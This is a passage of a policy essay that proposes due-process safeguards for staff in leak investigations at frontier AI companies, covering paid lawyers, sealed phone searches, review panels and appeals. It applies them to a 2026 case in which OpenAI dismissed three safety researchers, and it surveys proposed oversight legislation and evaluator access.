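Suppose a company interviews 50 people in a leak inquiry and pays for each to have five hours with a lawyer at $1,000 an hour. The total is $250,000, which is a lot for most employers but not for a frontier AI company. The company could pay for more hours if someone becomes a subject of the inquiry. Employees should choose their own lawyers.

The company should also confirm in writing that the employee can tell the lawyer anything relevant, including trade secrets. Otherwise, preparing a defense could look like an unauthorized disclosure. The risk to secrets is modest because the lawyer has a professional duty of confidentiality.

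Some of this money will go to people who did steal something. The company can ask recipients to promise repayment if a court finds against them, though it may never collect. A lawyer may advise a guilty client to say nothing, but the company can still treat a refusal to answer as grounds for dismissal and decide the case on its other evidence, so the client's silence doesn't block the inquiry.

### Searching a phone without reading all of it

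A company could investigate whether a researcher discussed an unreleased design with a named outsider without having a security officer scroll through the researcher's phone. An outside forensic firm could copy the phone that day and seal the copy. The company and the researcher's lawyer would then agree on dates and search terms, such as the outsider's name together with the design's code name. The lawyer would see the results first and remove private or privileged messages, and a neutral person would settle any disagreement before the company received the rest.

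The search terms have to be narrow. A search of Korbak's phone for "METR" might have returned a large part of his summer's work. In California it would also be safer for the researcher's lawyer to hire the firm and send the company the bill, because section 980 restricts employers' requests for passcodes and a firm working for the company might count as the employer.

The phone has to be copied before the lawyers argue about search terms, because a researcher who had stolen information could wipe it in the meantime. If the researcher won't hand over the phone, the company is no worse off than it is now. The bigger limitation is that an examiner usually can't recover messages that have already disappeared.

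### Review before punishment, and an appeal after it

The Tennessee Valley Authority's board of its own employees is a poor model. An AI company could instead use a panel of a board member, a senior researcher from another division and an outside employment lawyer. They would read the employee's account, ask about any recent safety reports and compare the penalty with those in earlier cases.

Reviewers can't tell whether an anonymous report led to a punishment unless they know who wrote it, but telling them could expose the author. One partial solution is to let the employee tell only the outside lawyer that they wrote the report. The lawyer would then check whether the managers involved had known or guessed this.

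Employees might also file a safety report the day before they expect to be caught. But the reviewers could see the dates, and they would usually give little weight to a report made after the inquiry began. The review doesn't have to slow the response to a theft, because the company can suspend someone's access at once and decide on punishment later, though the suspension needs its own time limit.

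A company that gives proper written reasons on the day it dismisses someone has good evidence that it didn't invent them later, though company lawyers tend to dislike written reasons because the employee can quote them in court. Protecting trade secrets is a weak excuse for withholding reasons, since a private letter can describe the conduct without repeating technical details. The letter should name the rule, the act and the date, not just allege a "breach of trust".

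OpenAI already has a body that could hear appeals. Transluce can take disagreements over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, which it describes as an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. But a researcher whom OpenAI dismisses for talking to an assessor has no known appeal. The committee couldn't hear every employment dispute, but it could hear appeals from dismissed safety staff, since such dismissals are presumably rare.

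### The September 2026 inquiry with these steps in place

If OpenAI had adopted all seven safeguards that summer, its list of permitted contacts would have had to cover Redwood Research, where Ryan Greenblatt then worked, on at least two subjects. Redwood took part in the Hugging Face inquiry, and Redwood and METR also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system from July 21 to August 11, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The three researchers could have checked the list to see whether they were allowed to discuss Astra's design with Greenblatt and whether they could use Signal.

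After The Information's article on September 1, OpenAI writes down the scope of its inquiry, which is to find out who gave the site the design details. It sends a preservation notice to everyone who could open the relevant files, and they turn off disappearing messages. Older messages are gone, but anyone who deletes a chat after that has to explain why.

When OpenAI suspects Korbak, Wang and Balesni, each receives a notice and sees a lawyer. An examiner then searches their phones for the leaked details. If their account is true, the examiner finds no leak, but may find disappearing messages. OpenAI can then close the leak case against them or look for better evidence. It can still pursue the other matters, but each needs its own notice, so the three researchers no longer share one accusation.

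| Researcher | What the reviewers could check | When dismissal might still follow |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | His messages to METR, and the dated rules on what he could say | He knowingly broke a rule that was already in force |
| Wang | Her requests to IT, the email log and her message to the executive | The records show that she read the executive's email deliberately |
| Balesni | The materials he shared, before and after he removed details | The edited versions still revealed secrets, and nobody had approved them |

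The reviewers would also have to either ask the researchers about the rumored board-level memo or leave it out. Wang's case seems the most likely to have ended differently, because her account is the easiest to check. The other two could still have ended as they did. According to EconoTimes, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Written reasons for the dismissals would have had to include the others.

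These safeguards would probably have extended the inquiry into October, with the researchers on paid leave and METR without its usual contact. Staff would have found the hidden recorder by then, so the reviewers might have met while the company was badly frightened, which could have made the reviewers harsher. OpenAI could also have decided it no longer trusted one of the researchers and dismissed that person at will, unless it had agreed to be bound by the review. The safeguards would not necessarily have helped identify The Information's source, and if one of the three was the source, they would have given that person more time and a lawyer.

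### What people have proposed

The dismissed researchers asked more for clearer rules than for fairer investigations. Korbak and colleagues wanted OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside groups, and to reaffirm publicly that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company. They also wanted it to stop developments that make models harder to monitor. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened, but the new access is narrower than they hoped. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

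AIWI, the whistleblower organization, has concentrated on company policies. It assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy and took its findings to the company's leadership, who said a revision was already under way. AIWI calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public commitment from a frontier AI company. OpenAI says the January 2026 version forbids retaliation against anyone who takes part in an investigation or who raises a concern in good faith. That is a good promise, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has kept it. Koch makes a similar criticism of the White House accord, arguing that a company that polices itself "shares only what it wants and hides the rest."

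Apart from the House Democrats' letter to Altman, lawmakers have mostly proposed rules on retaliation, audits and model releases. A bipartisan House bill from July would introduce audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). None of the main proposals appears to regulate how a company questions its staff, searches their phones or explains a dismissal. California could cover some of this fairly simply by adding written notice and written reasons to SB 53's protections for covered employees.

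The companies' own proposals concern outside evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and that Altman then made the same pledge for OpenAI. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published seven principles for assessors ten days after Altman's pledge, one of which would give companies time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

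### Safeguards that need an outside body

Five of the seven safeguards could work through an employment contract: notice, the warning, the lawyer, the phone examiner and written reasons. If the company broke the contract, the researcher could sue without help from a regulator. A list of permitted contacts can also work if the company is willing to approve them.

Pre-discipline review and an independent appeal are harder to secure this way. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, it took federal inspectors to notice that managers had skipped required reviews. No American agency licenses AI developers or routinely inspects how they treat safety staff. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have considered letting the government block unsafe models. An agency with that power might have some of the leverage that the NRC had over Millstone's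 owner, but it would still need authority over retaliation. The Senate draft, unlike the main frontier bills pending in December, would also override state AI laws, possibly including SB 53's whistleblower protections.

AI also has no neutral body like NASA to collect safety reports from the whole industry. Embedded assessors could do a little of this work, but they depend on the company for access. Transluce, for example, takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Assessors do have the right to describe their limits publicly, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". They could use this right to bargain for a further contract term requiring the company to tell them whenever it disciplines an employee it had approved to speak to them, and to let them interview that person. If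 the company refused, the assessors could report the refusal.
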